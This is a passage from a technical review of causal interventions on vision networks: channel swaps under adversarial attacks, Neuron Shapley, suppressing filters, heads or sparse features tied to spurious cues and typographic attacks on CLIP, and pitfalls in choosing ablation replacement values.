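Channel swaps are straightforward for adversarial examples because the clean image is available and every object is in the same place in both images. *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations* (Coppola and Lee, 2024) runs a network on the clean image and on the attacked one. It then replaces some of the first layer's channels in the clean run with those from the attacked run and computes the remaining layers as usual. It uses only images that the network labels correctly before any swap, so accuracy starts at 100%.

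Their most striking result concerns ResNet-20, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, whose first layer has 16 channels. The attack, Auto-PGD, takes many small steps and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Replacing one channel's clean values with its values from the attacked images lowered accuracy by up to 19 percentage points. Replacing three channels lowered it by up to 98 points, even though the other 13 kept their clean values. Most of the 560 possible groups of three had little effect.

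The number of channels an attack needs depends on the network. In a small network that distinguishes handwritten threes from sevens, an attack needed almost half of the 16 channels to do serious damage. In EfficientNetV2, a larger network that Coppola and Lee trained on a subset of ImageNet, some groups of four channels out of 32 lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. They tested only groups of up to four in that network because the number of combinations grows quickly with group size.

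The number of channels needed to cause the damage also depends on the attack. The team tried two other attacks on the CIFAR-10 network, Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's outputs. Both caused similar damage only when nearly all the channels had attacked values. One likely reason is that these attacks search for the smallest change that works, whereas Auto-PGD can use the full change it is allowed. Still, the groups of channels that changed the class scores most were largely the same for all three attacks, which suggests that some channels are weak points in general.

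Coppola and Lee found that filters with larger weights tended to rank as more vulnerable, perhaps because larger weights would amplify any change in the pixels. The evidence is weaker than it looks in their plot, which shows each of a network's channels up to 15 times, once for every group size, although the CIFAR-10 network has only 16 first-layer filters. If the explanation is right, a high rank may mean only that a channel passes on more of the attack. Scaling the changes in all channels to the same size before swapping them could show whether later layers are especially sensitive to that channel.

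The experiments show that certain channels must keep their clean values for the label to be correct. Restoring those values might still not repair an attacked run, because the other 13 channels might also be enough to break the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, recommends testing both whether an intervention restores a behaviour and whether one destroys it, swapping unrelated values as a control, and testing on new examples.

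Coppola and Lee may already have the data needed to test restoration in the CIFAR-10 network, although their paper does not analyse it for that purpose. They ran swaps of every size from one to 16 channels. Putting 13 attacked channels into a clean run produces exactly the same first-layer output as putting the other three channels from the clean run into the attacked run, and nothing in ResNet-20 bypasses the first layer. The accuracy for each group of 13 is therefore also the accuracy after restoring the other three.

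Later layers are also untested. Coppola and Lee chose the first layer because they expect a small change there to grow as it passes through the network. Swaps in later layers could show where evidence for the wrong class first appears and whether it is concentrated in a few channels or spread over many.

### Neuron Shapley: sharing credit among filters

Testing channels one at a time can miss those that duplicate each other, and testing every group of channels is impossible in a large network. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) introduced a method of the same name that estimates a channel's average effect over many groups. It adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members.

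Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the filters in the set S work normally. The output of every other filter stays at its average over a set of validation images. With *n* filters in total, the value of filter *i* is

valueᵢ = (1/n) × sum over all sets S without *i* of [V(S with *i*) − V(S)] / (number of such sets that are the same size as S)

An equivalent procedure starts with no working filters and turns them on one by one in a random order. A filter's value is how much performance rises when it is turned on, averaged over all possible orders.

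Suppose a class score is the larger of two channels' values, both are 4, and ablation sets a channel to zero. Ablating either channel alone leaves the score at 4, so single ablations suggest that neither matters. The Shapley value averages each channel's contribution over both orders of adding them. The first channel added raises the score from 0 to 4 and the second adds nothing, so each gets a value of 2.

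The result would be the same if the score were the smaller of the two channels. The first channel added would contribute nothing and the second would contribute 4, so each would again get 2. However, removing either channel would now reduce the score to zero. A Shapley value therefore shows that a channel contributes to a result, but only removing the channel shows whether the network can do without it.

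Ghorbani and Zou defend the Shapley value as the only rule that divides the whole performance among the filters and meets three requirements. A filter that never affects performance gets zero, two interchangeable filters get the same value, and if performance is the sum of two measures, each filter's value is the sum of its values under those measures.

Computing it exactly for Inception-v3, a later version of Inception with 17,216 filters, would take an impossible number of runs. The team instead samples random orders and concentrates on filters that might be among the 100 most important. It also skips sets with too many missing filters, because removing about 10% of the filters at random breaks the network. The calculation still took about 45 million runs and 21 hours on 100 machines.

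When V was ordinary accuracy, a few filters were critical. Removing the ten with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect.

### Removing the filters that an attack uses

To study attacks, Ghorbani and Zou changed the measure of performance to

V = attack success rate − accuracy on clean images

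A filter gets a high value if it helps the attack and does little for accuracy on clean images. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 of its range, and it succeeded if the network gave the image a randomly chosen wrong label. Removing the 16 filters with the highest values reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and accuracy on clean images from 74% to 67%.

An attack can fail while the network still gives a wrong answer, since it could choose a third label. Ghorbani and Zou report that the modified network correctly labelled a large portion of the attacked images. They also compared their ranking with neuron conductance, which extends Integrated Gradients to units inside the network. With conductance, they had to remove 20 filters to get the same reduction in attack success, and accuracy on clean images fell to 53.2%.

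The attacker had designed these images for the complete network. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that the modified network is still vulnerable to a new attack by someone who knows which filters were removed. The 16 filters were therefore necessary for one set of attacks to succeed, but they are not the only source of the network's vulnerability. The success rate of attacks designed for other networks also fell by 37% on average, so removing the filters offers some protection against an attacker without access to the modified network.

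The same question applies to newer repairs. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster approximation of Shapley values to choose filters, then searches for better weights instead of deleting the filters. On a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on traffic signs, the repair reduced attack success by 95.0% and 99.8%, and accuracy fell by less than one percent. This loss of accuracy is much smaller than Ghorbani and Zou's, though the networks were simpler and so was the attack, the one-step method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The team generated the attacked images before the repair, used some for the repair and kept the rest for the test. The result shows that the repair works on new images from the same attack, but not that it would withstand an attack designed for the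 repaired network.

### Filters and errors on faces

Ghorbani and Zou also applied their method to a network that classifies faces as male or female. The network was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and was 98% accurate on CelebA test images. It was only 54.7% accurate for black women in PPB, a collection made to compare accuracy across groups. The team used accuracy on half of PPB as V, removed the filters with the most negative values, and tested the network on the other half. Accuracy for black women rose to 81.9%, and accuracy on CelebA fell only a little.

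Accuracy for black women rose by 27.2 points, a large improvement, but the figures suggest that accuracy for men fell. Average accuracy on PPB rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, a gain of 6.8 points. Ghorbani and Zou describe the four groups, black and white women and men, as equally represented. If so, the gain for black women accounts for the whole increase, because a quarter of 27.2 is 6.8. White women's accuracy also improved substantially, so accuracy for the two groups of men must have fallen by about as much in total.

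One would expect this if removing the filters made the network classify more faces as female. The filters may not have contained anything specific to black women's faces. A simple control would be to keep all the filters, lower the score required for "female", and compare the results for the four groups.

Later methods include fairness in the measure itself. In *FairFLRep*, Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) look for units that contribute to differences in prediction quality between groups and adjust those units' weights. Their experiments support considering fairness both when choosing the units and when repairing them.

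### Channels that change under corruption

For images with noise, blur or fog, Yang and colleagues ask which channels stay stable. They define a pathway as the whole calculation that leads from the image to one channel, and measure its sensitivity to a corruption as

sensitivity = average over images of (size of the change in the channel / size of the change in the image)

A pathway is robust if its sensitivity is below a chosen threshold, γ. For example, if fog changes an image by 0.2 on the normalised scale and a channel by 0.05, the sensitivity is 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25, so the pathway is robust for γ = 0.3 but not for γ = 0.2.

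The definition deliberately leaves out whether a channel is useful. A channel that is always zero would count as perfectly robust, and one that responds to fog would count as sensitive even if no class score depended on it.

In a ResNet-18, the share of robust features declined with depth at any given threshold, and most of these features were in the first stage. This pattern held for Gaussian noise, fog and other corruptions. The later layers aren't necessarily at fault, because they receive input that has already changed, and a late channel that correctly passes on a faulty signal also counts as sensitive.

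To find out whether robust pathways matter for accuracy, the team ranked the first-stage channels by sensitivity and divided them into two halves. They kept one half and set the other to zero. They then trained a new linear layer on the network's final feature maps, using clean images, and measured

robustness gap = accuracy on clean images − accuracy on corrupted images

The gap was smaller with the robust half than with the sensitive half for all 15 corruptions. Yang and colleagues describe this as evidence of the channels' causal role.

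The ablation is a real intervention, but it supports a narrower claim. The team grouped the channels by how much they change under corruption, so keeping the stable half guarantees that the next layer receives a smaller change, and a smaller gap is unsurprising. The two halves may also differ in other ways that could explain the result. For example, stable channels might respond to coarse shapes and sensitive ones to fine texture.

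Training a new last layer limits the claim further. It makes the comparison fairer, because the original network might barely work with half of its first-stage channels missing. But the experiment then measures how well a new classifier can use the remaining information, so it doesn't show why the original network mislabelled a foggy photograph. The gap between clean and corrupted accuracy can also mislead, because it shrinks if accuracy falls on clean images and stays the same on corrupted ones.

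A channel swap would be a more direct test of the original errors. One could run the unmodified network on a foggy photograph, restore the clean values of the most sensitive channels, and check whether the network then predicts the correct label. A better control than restoring an equal number of stable channels would be to restore other channels that the fog changes by the same amount, because the stable channels' values have hardly changed.

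### Training with more robust filters

Yang and colleagues used their findings to design a training method called Suppress and Diversify. Early in training, it repeatedly compares the first stage's output on clean and altered images and saves the version of the filters that scores best on a combination of stability and training progress. It then keeps the more robust half of these filters. To replace the rest, it copies the kept filters, shuffles the order of their input channels and flips or transposes their weights. Ordinary training then continues with the new set of filters fixed in the network.

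The table shows accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs and the relative error score on ImageNet-C (lower is better). The starred networks were trained with a modern recipe, for longer and on more varied images.

| Network | Clean accuracy, without → with | Corruption error, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7% → 74.5% | 76.7 → 72.4 |
| VGG19 | 73.9% → 75.9% | 81.6 → 79.7 |
| MobileNetV2* | 72.1% → 72.5% | 86.1 → 78.5 |
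| ResNet-50* | 80.7% → 79.5% | 66.5 → 61.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Base* | 84.0% → 82.9% | 53.6 → 50.7 |

This method produces one network that handles all the corruptions, whereas AR2 trained a separate network for each. The gains are moderate. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base each lost about one point of clean accuracy, although VGG19 and MobileNetV2 gained some. Yang and colleagues call this trade-off a limitation and suggest that stabilising pathways may suppress features that help with clean images. They also tried keeping the original network alongside the new one and using the size of the first layer's output to choose which one labels each image. This brought clean accuracy back to 75.6% for the ordinary ResNet-50, almost its original level, but only to 79.7% for the starred ResNet-50 and 83.4% for ConvNeXt-Base.

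The averages also hide large differences between corruptions. For the starred ResNet-50, the error score fell from 80.7 to 54.7 on pixelated images and from 67.5 to 57.0 on Gaussian noise, but rose from 48.8 to 52.5 on fog. It also rose on snow and brightened images. The method could make this network worse for a user who mainly expects bad weather. Transformers gained less. A small vision transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes barely improved on the corresponding version of ImageNet-C, from 76.2 to 76.1, though it did better on some other tests.

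Further experiments with ResNet-18 make it less clear that robust pathways cause the improvement. The baseline labelled 32.9% of ImageNet-C images correctly. Selecting stable filters raised this to 33.5%, and diversifying them with altered copies raised it to 34.8%, so most of the benefit came from the copies. The kind of alteration hardly mattered. In a separate comparison, flipping and shuffling the weights gave 35.6%, while adding random noise to them gave between 35.3% and 35.5%. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs with different random seeds, whose accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%.

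The method helped most when applied to the first stage. Applying it near the end of the network lowered accuracy on corrupted images to 30.6%, below the baseline. This fits the idea that changes need to be stopped before they spread through later layers. But it would also fit a simpler explanation, that replacing half of the filters is harmless or even useful in the first stage, where they detect simple patterns, and destructive in later stages, where they detect complicated ones. Diversifying a random half of the first-stage filters, or the most sensitive half, would show how much of the gain depends on choosing the robust ones.

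## Which channels carry spurious cues, and does removing them repair the model?

Suppressing a channel can test a claim about what the network uses it for. Suppose a researcher claims that one channel responds to graffiti and that the network uses it to recognise freight cars. If she is right, suppressing the channel should stop the network from labelling a graffiti-covered wall as a freight car and leave the labels of most other images unchanged. If many unrelated images also lose their correct labels, the network probably uses the channel to recognise other things too.

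### Measuring a repair

Average accuracy is a poor measure of such a repair because images on which a cue misleads are usually rare. Researchers therefore divide the test images into groups by label and cue. Waterbirds, a common test, pastes photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, and the classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. This gives four groups. The usual measure, which *SAGE* (2026) defines, is

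worst-group accuracy = lowest accuracy among all combinations of label and cue

A test set might have 450 waterbirds on water, 450 landbirds on land, 50 waterbirds on land and 50 landbirds on water. A network that uses only the background would then have an average accuracy of 90% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

A repair can raise accuracy on the worst group by lowering it on the others. To detect this, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) also reports equal-group accuracy, the unweighted average of the groups' accuracies.

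Removing a channel can reduce accuracy on some images even when the channel has been correctly identified as carrying a spurious cue. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, point out that a sea background helps to identify a seagull in ordinary photographs. If a channel carries only the sea, suppressing it should help where the sea misleads the model, hurt a little where the sea supported the right label, and change nothing in pictures without any sea.

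### Deleting units that respond to text

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, which introduced the MILAN labelling method, also used the labels to repair a network. The team trained a new ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 images each. They wrote the correct class name in the top left corner of half the images, so the network could learn to classify from the text. In the test set, every image carried a randomly chosen class name, which was usually wrong. The network labelled 58.8% of these images correctly, compared with 69.9% on test data without the spurious text.

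MILAN then described 1,024 of the network's units, and 300 of the descriptions contained the word "text", "word" or "letter". The team removed each of these 300 units on its own and measured the effect on validation images, which resembled the training images. They then set the units to zero one after another, starting with those whose removal had done the least harm. After 13 units were zeroed, accuracy on the misleading test images had risen by 4.9 points to 63.7%, closing about 44% of the gap.

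The team used the misleading images to choose the number of deletions, 13. A developer would not normally have such images, and one who looked only at validation accuracy would have stopped after eight deletions, with a gain of 3.1 points.

As a control, the team sorted all the units by the same validation test, regardless of their descriptions, and deleted them in that order. Accuracy rose by less than one point. This control is better than random deletion in one respect, because both orders begin with units that can be removed with little harm to the network. The difference in results must therefore come from the descriptions.

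The order of deletion may have limited the repair. Half of the validation images carried the correct class name, so units that help the network read the name also raise validation accuracy. The procedure treats these units as important and deletes them late, so the first 13 deletions may have been the text units that the network relied on least.

### Suppressing sparse features

Deleting a unit that responds to several unrelated things removes all of them. The features of a sparse autoencoder may allow a more precise cut. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, describe the procedure. They run the autoencoder on a layer's activations and save the part that it fails to reproduce. They then change the chosen feature, rebuild the activations and add the saved part back. If they set the feature to zero, everything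 else cancels out and the result is

new activations = old activations − feature's activation × feature's direction

The rest of the network then continues from the new activations.

In one example, a classifier using CLIP's features labeled a photograph "blue jay". When the team reduced a feature for blue feathers, the label changed to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue. In another, they suppressed a feature for sand throughout a beach scene in DINOv2. A classifier that labels each region then changed the sand's label to "earth" or "water" and kept its labels for the other regions. Both edits were as selective as a repair should be. But feathers and sand are real evidence for these labels rather than spurious cues, and a few chosen examples don't show how often the method fails.

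Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured the effect on spurious cues. They used Waterbirds and a version of CelebA in which the task is to tell men from women and the cue is blond hair. In each layer, they selected every feature for which

average activation with the cue − average activation without it > τ

and set the selected features to zero. They chose the threshold τ on validation images to maximise both overall and worst-group accuracy. As a control, they applied the same rule to CLIP's original units. The table shows the layer with the best result for each dataset (for CelebA, a neighbouring layer did equally well on the worst group).

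| Dataset and layer | Measure | Original model | Units suppressed | Sparse features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, layer 7 | Overall accuracy | 92.8% | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| CelebA, layer 7 | Worst-group accuracy | 77.8% | 77.8% | 81.1% |
| Waterbirds, layer 2 | Overall accuracy | 68.8% | 68.8% | 72.0% |
| Waterbirds, layer 2 | Worst-group accuracy | 22.4% | 22.4% | 24.6% |

The sparse features did better than the units, but the improvements are small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 photographs, which would mean the repair corrected six of them. On Waterbirds, the repaired model still mislabelled three quarters of the worst group, and suppression in seven of the twelve layers did not change worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy rose further, to 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds, when Joseph and colleagues accepted a loss of up to 4% in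 the other groups.

Removing the background later in the model may work better. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports a 22.6% improvement in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after deleting background concepts from the embedding, the list of numbers CLIP outputs for an image, possibly because no later layers remain to rebuild the background from other features. But the two results come from different methods, so the position in the network may not explain the difference.

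### Graffiti and freight cars

Joseph and colleagues needed images sorted by cue to select their features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows how to find a spurious feature by tracing how a transformer classifies a single image. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and averaged each feature's activation over the image. The features and the connections between them form the residual replacement model, a simplified substitute for the transformer.

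To estimate how much an earlier feature *u* affects the class score through a later feature *v*, they multiply three numbers:

effect = (slope of the score with respect to *v*) × (slope of *v* with respect to *u*) × (*u* − its median over the dataset)

Suppose the graffiti feature has a value of 3 on a photograph and a median of 0. If each unit of graffiti raises the freight-car feature by 0.5, and each unit of that feature raises the class score by 2, the effect is 3 points.

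The search starts at the last layer and keeps the few features that affect the score most. It then moves back one layer, keeps the features with the strongest connections to those it has already kept, and repeats this until it reaches the first layer. For a picture labelled "freight car", the search found a late freight-car feature that drew on earlier features for wheels, containers and graffiti.

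The team applied this to seven ImageNet classes for which earlier research had reported spurious cues. For each class, they traced one image that contained the cue, picked out the spurious feature by eye and suppressed it. They then used AUC to measure how well the class score separated images of the class from images that showed only the cue, such as graffiti without a freight car.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
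|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| Spurious feature suppressed | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

SpuFix, an earlier repair that analyses all the training images of a class, is the team's upper limit. Suppressing one feature achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement. An image with only the cue outscored a real example in 9.6% of pairs, down from 14.6%. Since the team had chosen each feature from a single image, this result is good evidence that the features matter for other images too.

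The evidence that genuine examples were unharmed is weaker. Seven classes supply only 350 of the 50,000 validation images, so even a serious loss among them would barely change overall accuracy. The AUC could also rise despite such a loss, because it compares only scores for "freight car". If the repair lowers this score a little on real freight cars and a lot on graffiti, the AUC rises, but some real freight cars may now be labeled as a similar vehicle. Measuring accuracy on freight cars with and without graffiti would show whether this happened. Suppressing the feature for wheels instead would show whether the improvement is specific to graffiti.

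### Attention heads that read words

CLIP learned a text shortcut without researchers planting one. It labels an image by choosing the caption that matches it best, and its training images often contained writing, so a written word can override the rest of the picture. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows an example of this, called a typographic attack, in which CLIP labels a picture of a cat "goose" after somebody adds the word "Goose" to it.

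Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced the problem to a small number of attention heads. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much attention each head gave to that area:

text score = attention from the class token to patches with text / its attention to all patches

They switched off heads one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, by stopping each from writing to the class token. They left a head off if this raised accuracy on training images with misleading words. The search ended when accuracy on clean images would have fallen by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row brought no improvement. The table gives results for five sizes of CLIP on 100 ImageNet classes. The last column shows a separate test in which the model had to recognise a written word from a short list.

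| Model | Heads switched off | Accuracy with misleading words | Accuracy on clean images | Word recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% → 75.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
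| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

As the diagnosis predicts, the repair raised accuracy by 17 to 22 points on images where words misled the model and changed it by less than one point on clean images. It also made the model much worse at recognizing words, as expected if these heads carry text. The search selected heads for their effect on similar images, so results on other collections are more convincing. On RTA-100, a separate set of 1,000 attacked images, accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points.

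The problem also matters outside benchmarks. In a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading text lowered accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%. Switching off the text heads raised accuracy to 81.4%.

Removing the words from the picture is a more effective practical defence than switching off heads. Hufe and colleagues used a text detector to find the words and blurred them. All five models then did better than with the heads switched off, with ViT-G reaching 79.6% instead of 68.8%. However, the detector has to run on every image, whereas switching off heads is a permanent change that adds no computation afterwards. The experiment also let the team check the diagnosis. When they blurred the words and switched off the heads as well, accuracy was between 1.1 points lower and about the same as with blurring alone, so the heads made little difference to recognising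 objects once the words were gone.

Liu and colleagues selected heads to suppress without using class labels, and compared them with random heads. They trained a separate set of sparse features for each head and collected the images that activated each feature most. In a head for objects, the images for each feature are usually similar, such as pictures of mallards, while in a text head they have little in common except writing. The team therefore suppressed the heads whose images were unusually dissimilar. This raised average accuracy on RTA-100 across five CLIP models from 55.1% to 69.9%, compared with 66.1% for Dyslexify. Accuracy on clean images fell from 81.5% to 80.5%.

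The control used 20 random sets of heads for each model, each with as many heads as the chosen set and from the same late layers. On images with misleading words, the average effect of a random set ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the model. Random sets also hurt performance on clean images much more, with average losses of 3.9 to 11.6 points. The chosen heads beat the best of the 20 random sets in every model, but by only 0.2 points in the largest.

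The best random sets of heads raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points, so even a large gain doesn't show that the selected heads are the right ones. Liu and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about images and found that random heads did about as well as chosen ones on the easier attacks. They don't claim that their selection is better there.

They also tried suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong compared with its output on clean images. This reduced the average accuracy loss on clean images from 1.0 to 0.2 points, but it also lowered accuracy on RTA-100 from 69.9% to 67.7%.

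### Comparison with retraining the last layer

A developer can also repair a network without deciding which units are at fault. She retrains only the last layer, using balanced data in which the cue is equally common in every class. Hakemi and colleagues cite a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that networks trained in the usual way do learn the genuine features of a class, but rely on them too little. Retraining can therefore help, because new weights in the last layer can increase that reliance.

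In a network such as ResNet-50, setting a final channel to zero is the same as giving it a weight of zero for every class. Retraining the last layer can do this too, but it can also reduce the weight partly or give more weight to a channel for beaks. With enough balanced data, retraining should therefore do at least as well as zeroing final channels. Zeroing channels in an earlier layer might still do better, because it changes the final channels.

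The experiments with MILAN, the residual replacement model and CLIP's sparse features do not include this comparison. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a similar one for language models, in a task where a linear classifier had learned to predict people's professions from biased data. Its yardstick is a classifier trained on balanced data, which suggests the following score:

share of the repair achieved = (accuracy after ablation − biased accuracy) / (balanced accuracy − biased accuracy)

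If a biased classifier scores 60%, ablation raises its score to 70%, and a classifier trained on balanced data scores 90%, then ablation has closed a third of the gap. Experiments on images could easily include the same calculation.

Whitening transforms a layer's features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally, and a new linear classifier then learns from them. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, this raised both worst-group and equal-group accuracy for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, although nobody had located a unit for the spurious cues (the background in Waterbirds and gender in this version of CelebA). Because worst-group accuracy can improve without any diagnosis, a gain from suppressing one unit supports a claim about that unit only if suppressing other units works less well.

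Retraining on balanced data requires people to know the cue and to label enough images for it. Hakemi and colleagues avoid labelling images by group and change a single weight. They treat the cue as a class, train a copy of the network's last layer to recognise it, and find the connection that contributes most to that class. They then replace that connection's weight in the original network with a calculated value. They report results that match or exceed those of methods that retrain the network. Changing one weight can be enough to change a decision, so the cue may still involve many other connections.

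### Does the unit encode only the named cue?

A repair can succeed for a reason unrelated to the cue. If the worst group in Waterbirds is waterbirds on land, any change that makes the network answer "waterbird" more often will raise that group's accuracy, even if the suppressed unit has nothing to do with backgrounds. Ghorbani and Zou's result on faces raised the same doubt, and the same control applies here, which is to lower the score at which the intact network answers "waterbird". If this changes the four groups' accuracies as much as the repair did, the repair provides no evidence about the background.

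The unit may also respond to something broader than its name suggests. Liu and colleagues added borders to images and filled the borders with real words, scrambled letter shapes, a texture, a solid colour or nothing. They then ranked the heads by their response to each kind of border. The rankings for real words and scrambled letters were similar, with a correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B and 0.79 in ViT-H. The heads therefore respond to the look of writing, even when it is unreadable.

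The team then compared each ranking with the measured effect of suppressing each head. In ViT-H, the rankings from real words and scrambled letters predicted these effects moderately well, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.39, while those from borders without writing reached no more than 0.18. But in the smaller ViT-B, a solid or empty border gave a correlation of about 0.55, nearly as high as the 0.57 for real words, so some of its "text heads" probably respond to image edges in general. Suppressing these heads still protects the model against misleading words, because it removes the cue along with whatever else they carry.

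Whether that other content matters depends on the test images. A feature for graffiti might also respond to murals and circus posters, and suppressing it would look harmless in a test set that contains neither. When Hufe and colleagues switched off eight heads in a ViT-B, its accuracy on clean photographs rose slightly. A developer who tested only those photographs might conclude that the heads did nothing useful, although the model had lost more than half of its ability to recognise written words.

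## When do channel interventions mislead?

A channel intervention tests a network in an artificial state. Whether a channel looks important can depend on the replacement value, output and comparison the tester chooses.

### The replacement value

In the earlier drake example, setting a channel to zero lowered the class score seven times as much as setting it to its mean, because zeroing also removed the amount that the channel adds on a typical image. Zeroing a channel before the last layer can also give later filters an input they never received during training. For example, if the channel's values lie between 4 and 6 on every image, the later filters' response to a zero may be meaningless.

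*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero to be the more disruptive replacement value in transformers. Transformer components share the residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one can disturb relevant ones later in the network. The search for a task-specific circuit had to keep more components to preserve the model's performance when it used zeros.

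The choice between setting a unit to zero and setting it to its average matters more when that average is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated units in seven language models both ways and compared the losses in accuracy. The two sets of results correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models with means close to zero, but at 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means often differ clearly from zero.

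In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, by contrast, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting feature maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. This is possibly because many channels output zero on most images, since the layer sets negative sums to zero. A channel that is 0 on half of the images and 10 on the other half has a mean of 5, which no image produces.

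Resampling avoids such values. It inserts the channel's map from another, randomly chosen image, and repeats this for many images:

mean ablation: effect = original score − score with the average map

resampling: effect = original score − average of the scores with maps from other images

Suppose the channel that is either 0 or 10 feeds a later unit that passes on only the amount above 6. On a photograph where the channel is 10, the unit passes on 4. Replacing the channel with its mean of 5 reduces the unit's output to 0, so the effect is 4. Resampling inserts 0 half of the time and 10 the other half, so the unit passes on 2 on average and the effect is 2. In the last layer of ResNet-50, the two methods always agree because the score is a weighted sum of the channels.

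*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, describes resampling as probably the most principled option because every inserted value occurs naturally. The combination of values may still be unnatural, since the other channels keep their values from the original photograph.

The choice of reference images also determines what an ablation removes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing activations with mean or resampled values removes only the information that varies across the reference set. If nearly every photograph of a ridgeback includes a collar, replacing a collar channel with its average over ridgebacks leaves the evidence of a collar in place, and the network will seem not to need it. An average over all ImageNet classes would remove most of that evidence.

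Two other proposals choose the constant differently. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) sets a unit to its most common value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that minimizes the model's error. If the error still rises sharply with that constant, it would rise at least as much with any other, so the model must depend on the unit's value varying from input to input.

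Swaps raise the same issue, because the tester has to choose the second version of the input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of altering a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". One added random noise to the model's representation of the landmark, and the other replaced the landmark with the Colosseum. In GPT-2 XL, the peak importance measured for certain layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. In a smaller model, the two methods picked out different attention heads, and a head that normally helps the model seemed to harm it under noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces. They recommend replacing words instead, but don't claim that the results obtained with noise are wrong.

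When testing a spurious cue in a photograph, it is better to swap in channel activations from a realistic edit, such as the same dog without its collar, than from a blanked or noisy copy. This doesn't apply to failures on corrupted images, where the noisy activations are what need explaining.

An easy precaution is to repeat the test with a second replacement value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does for its main experiments on language models. If setting a channel to zero has an effect but setting it to its mean does not, the network probably depends on the channel's usual level rather than on the information it carries about a particular image.

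### Compensation by other components

Ablating one of two channels that supply the same evidence has little effect, as in the Neuron Shapley example, where the second channel was already active before the ablation. An ablation can also have little effect because a later component changes its behaviour in response and compensates. *The Hydra Effect* calls this self-repair and documents it in language models.

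Setting a channel to zero can understate its direct contribution to the class score if a later channel compensates. For example, channel A in a convolutional network might add 4 to the score and also suppress a later channel B, which carries similar evidence. In the intact network, B is 0. When the tester sets A to zero, the suppression ends and B adds 3, so the score falls by only 1. If the tester repeats the ablation while holding B at 0, the score falls by 4.

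Both measurements are correct. A developer who deleted A would see the drop of 1. The drop of 4 measures A's contribution to the original decision, so it is the relevant figure for explaining an error. Recording the later channels before and after the ablation shows whether the two measurements will differ.

Transformers can compensate for a removed component even without a backup. Before each attention step and each small network, they rescale every token's numbers to a standard spread, so removing a component with large values tends to enlarge the remaining values. Compensation can only occur after the point of intervention, so it can affect tests of ResNet-50's early channels but not its last ones.

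### One channel with several jobs

A network often has more features to represent than units, so its units must share them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows this in a very small model that had to compress 32 features into 8 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Each feature was absent 95% of the time. The model dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 with its 8 units. Sharing works because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere, but it also means that ablating a single unit can damage several unrelated features.

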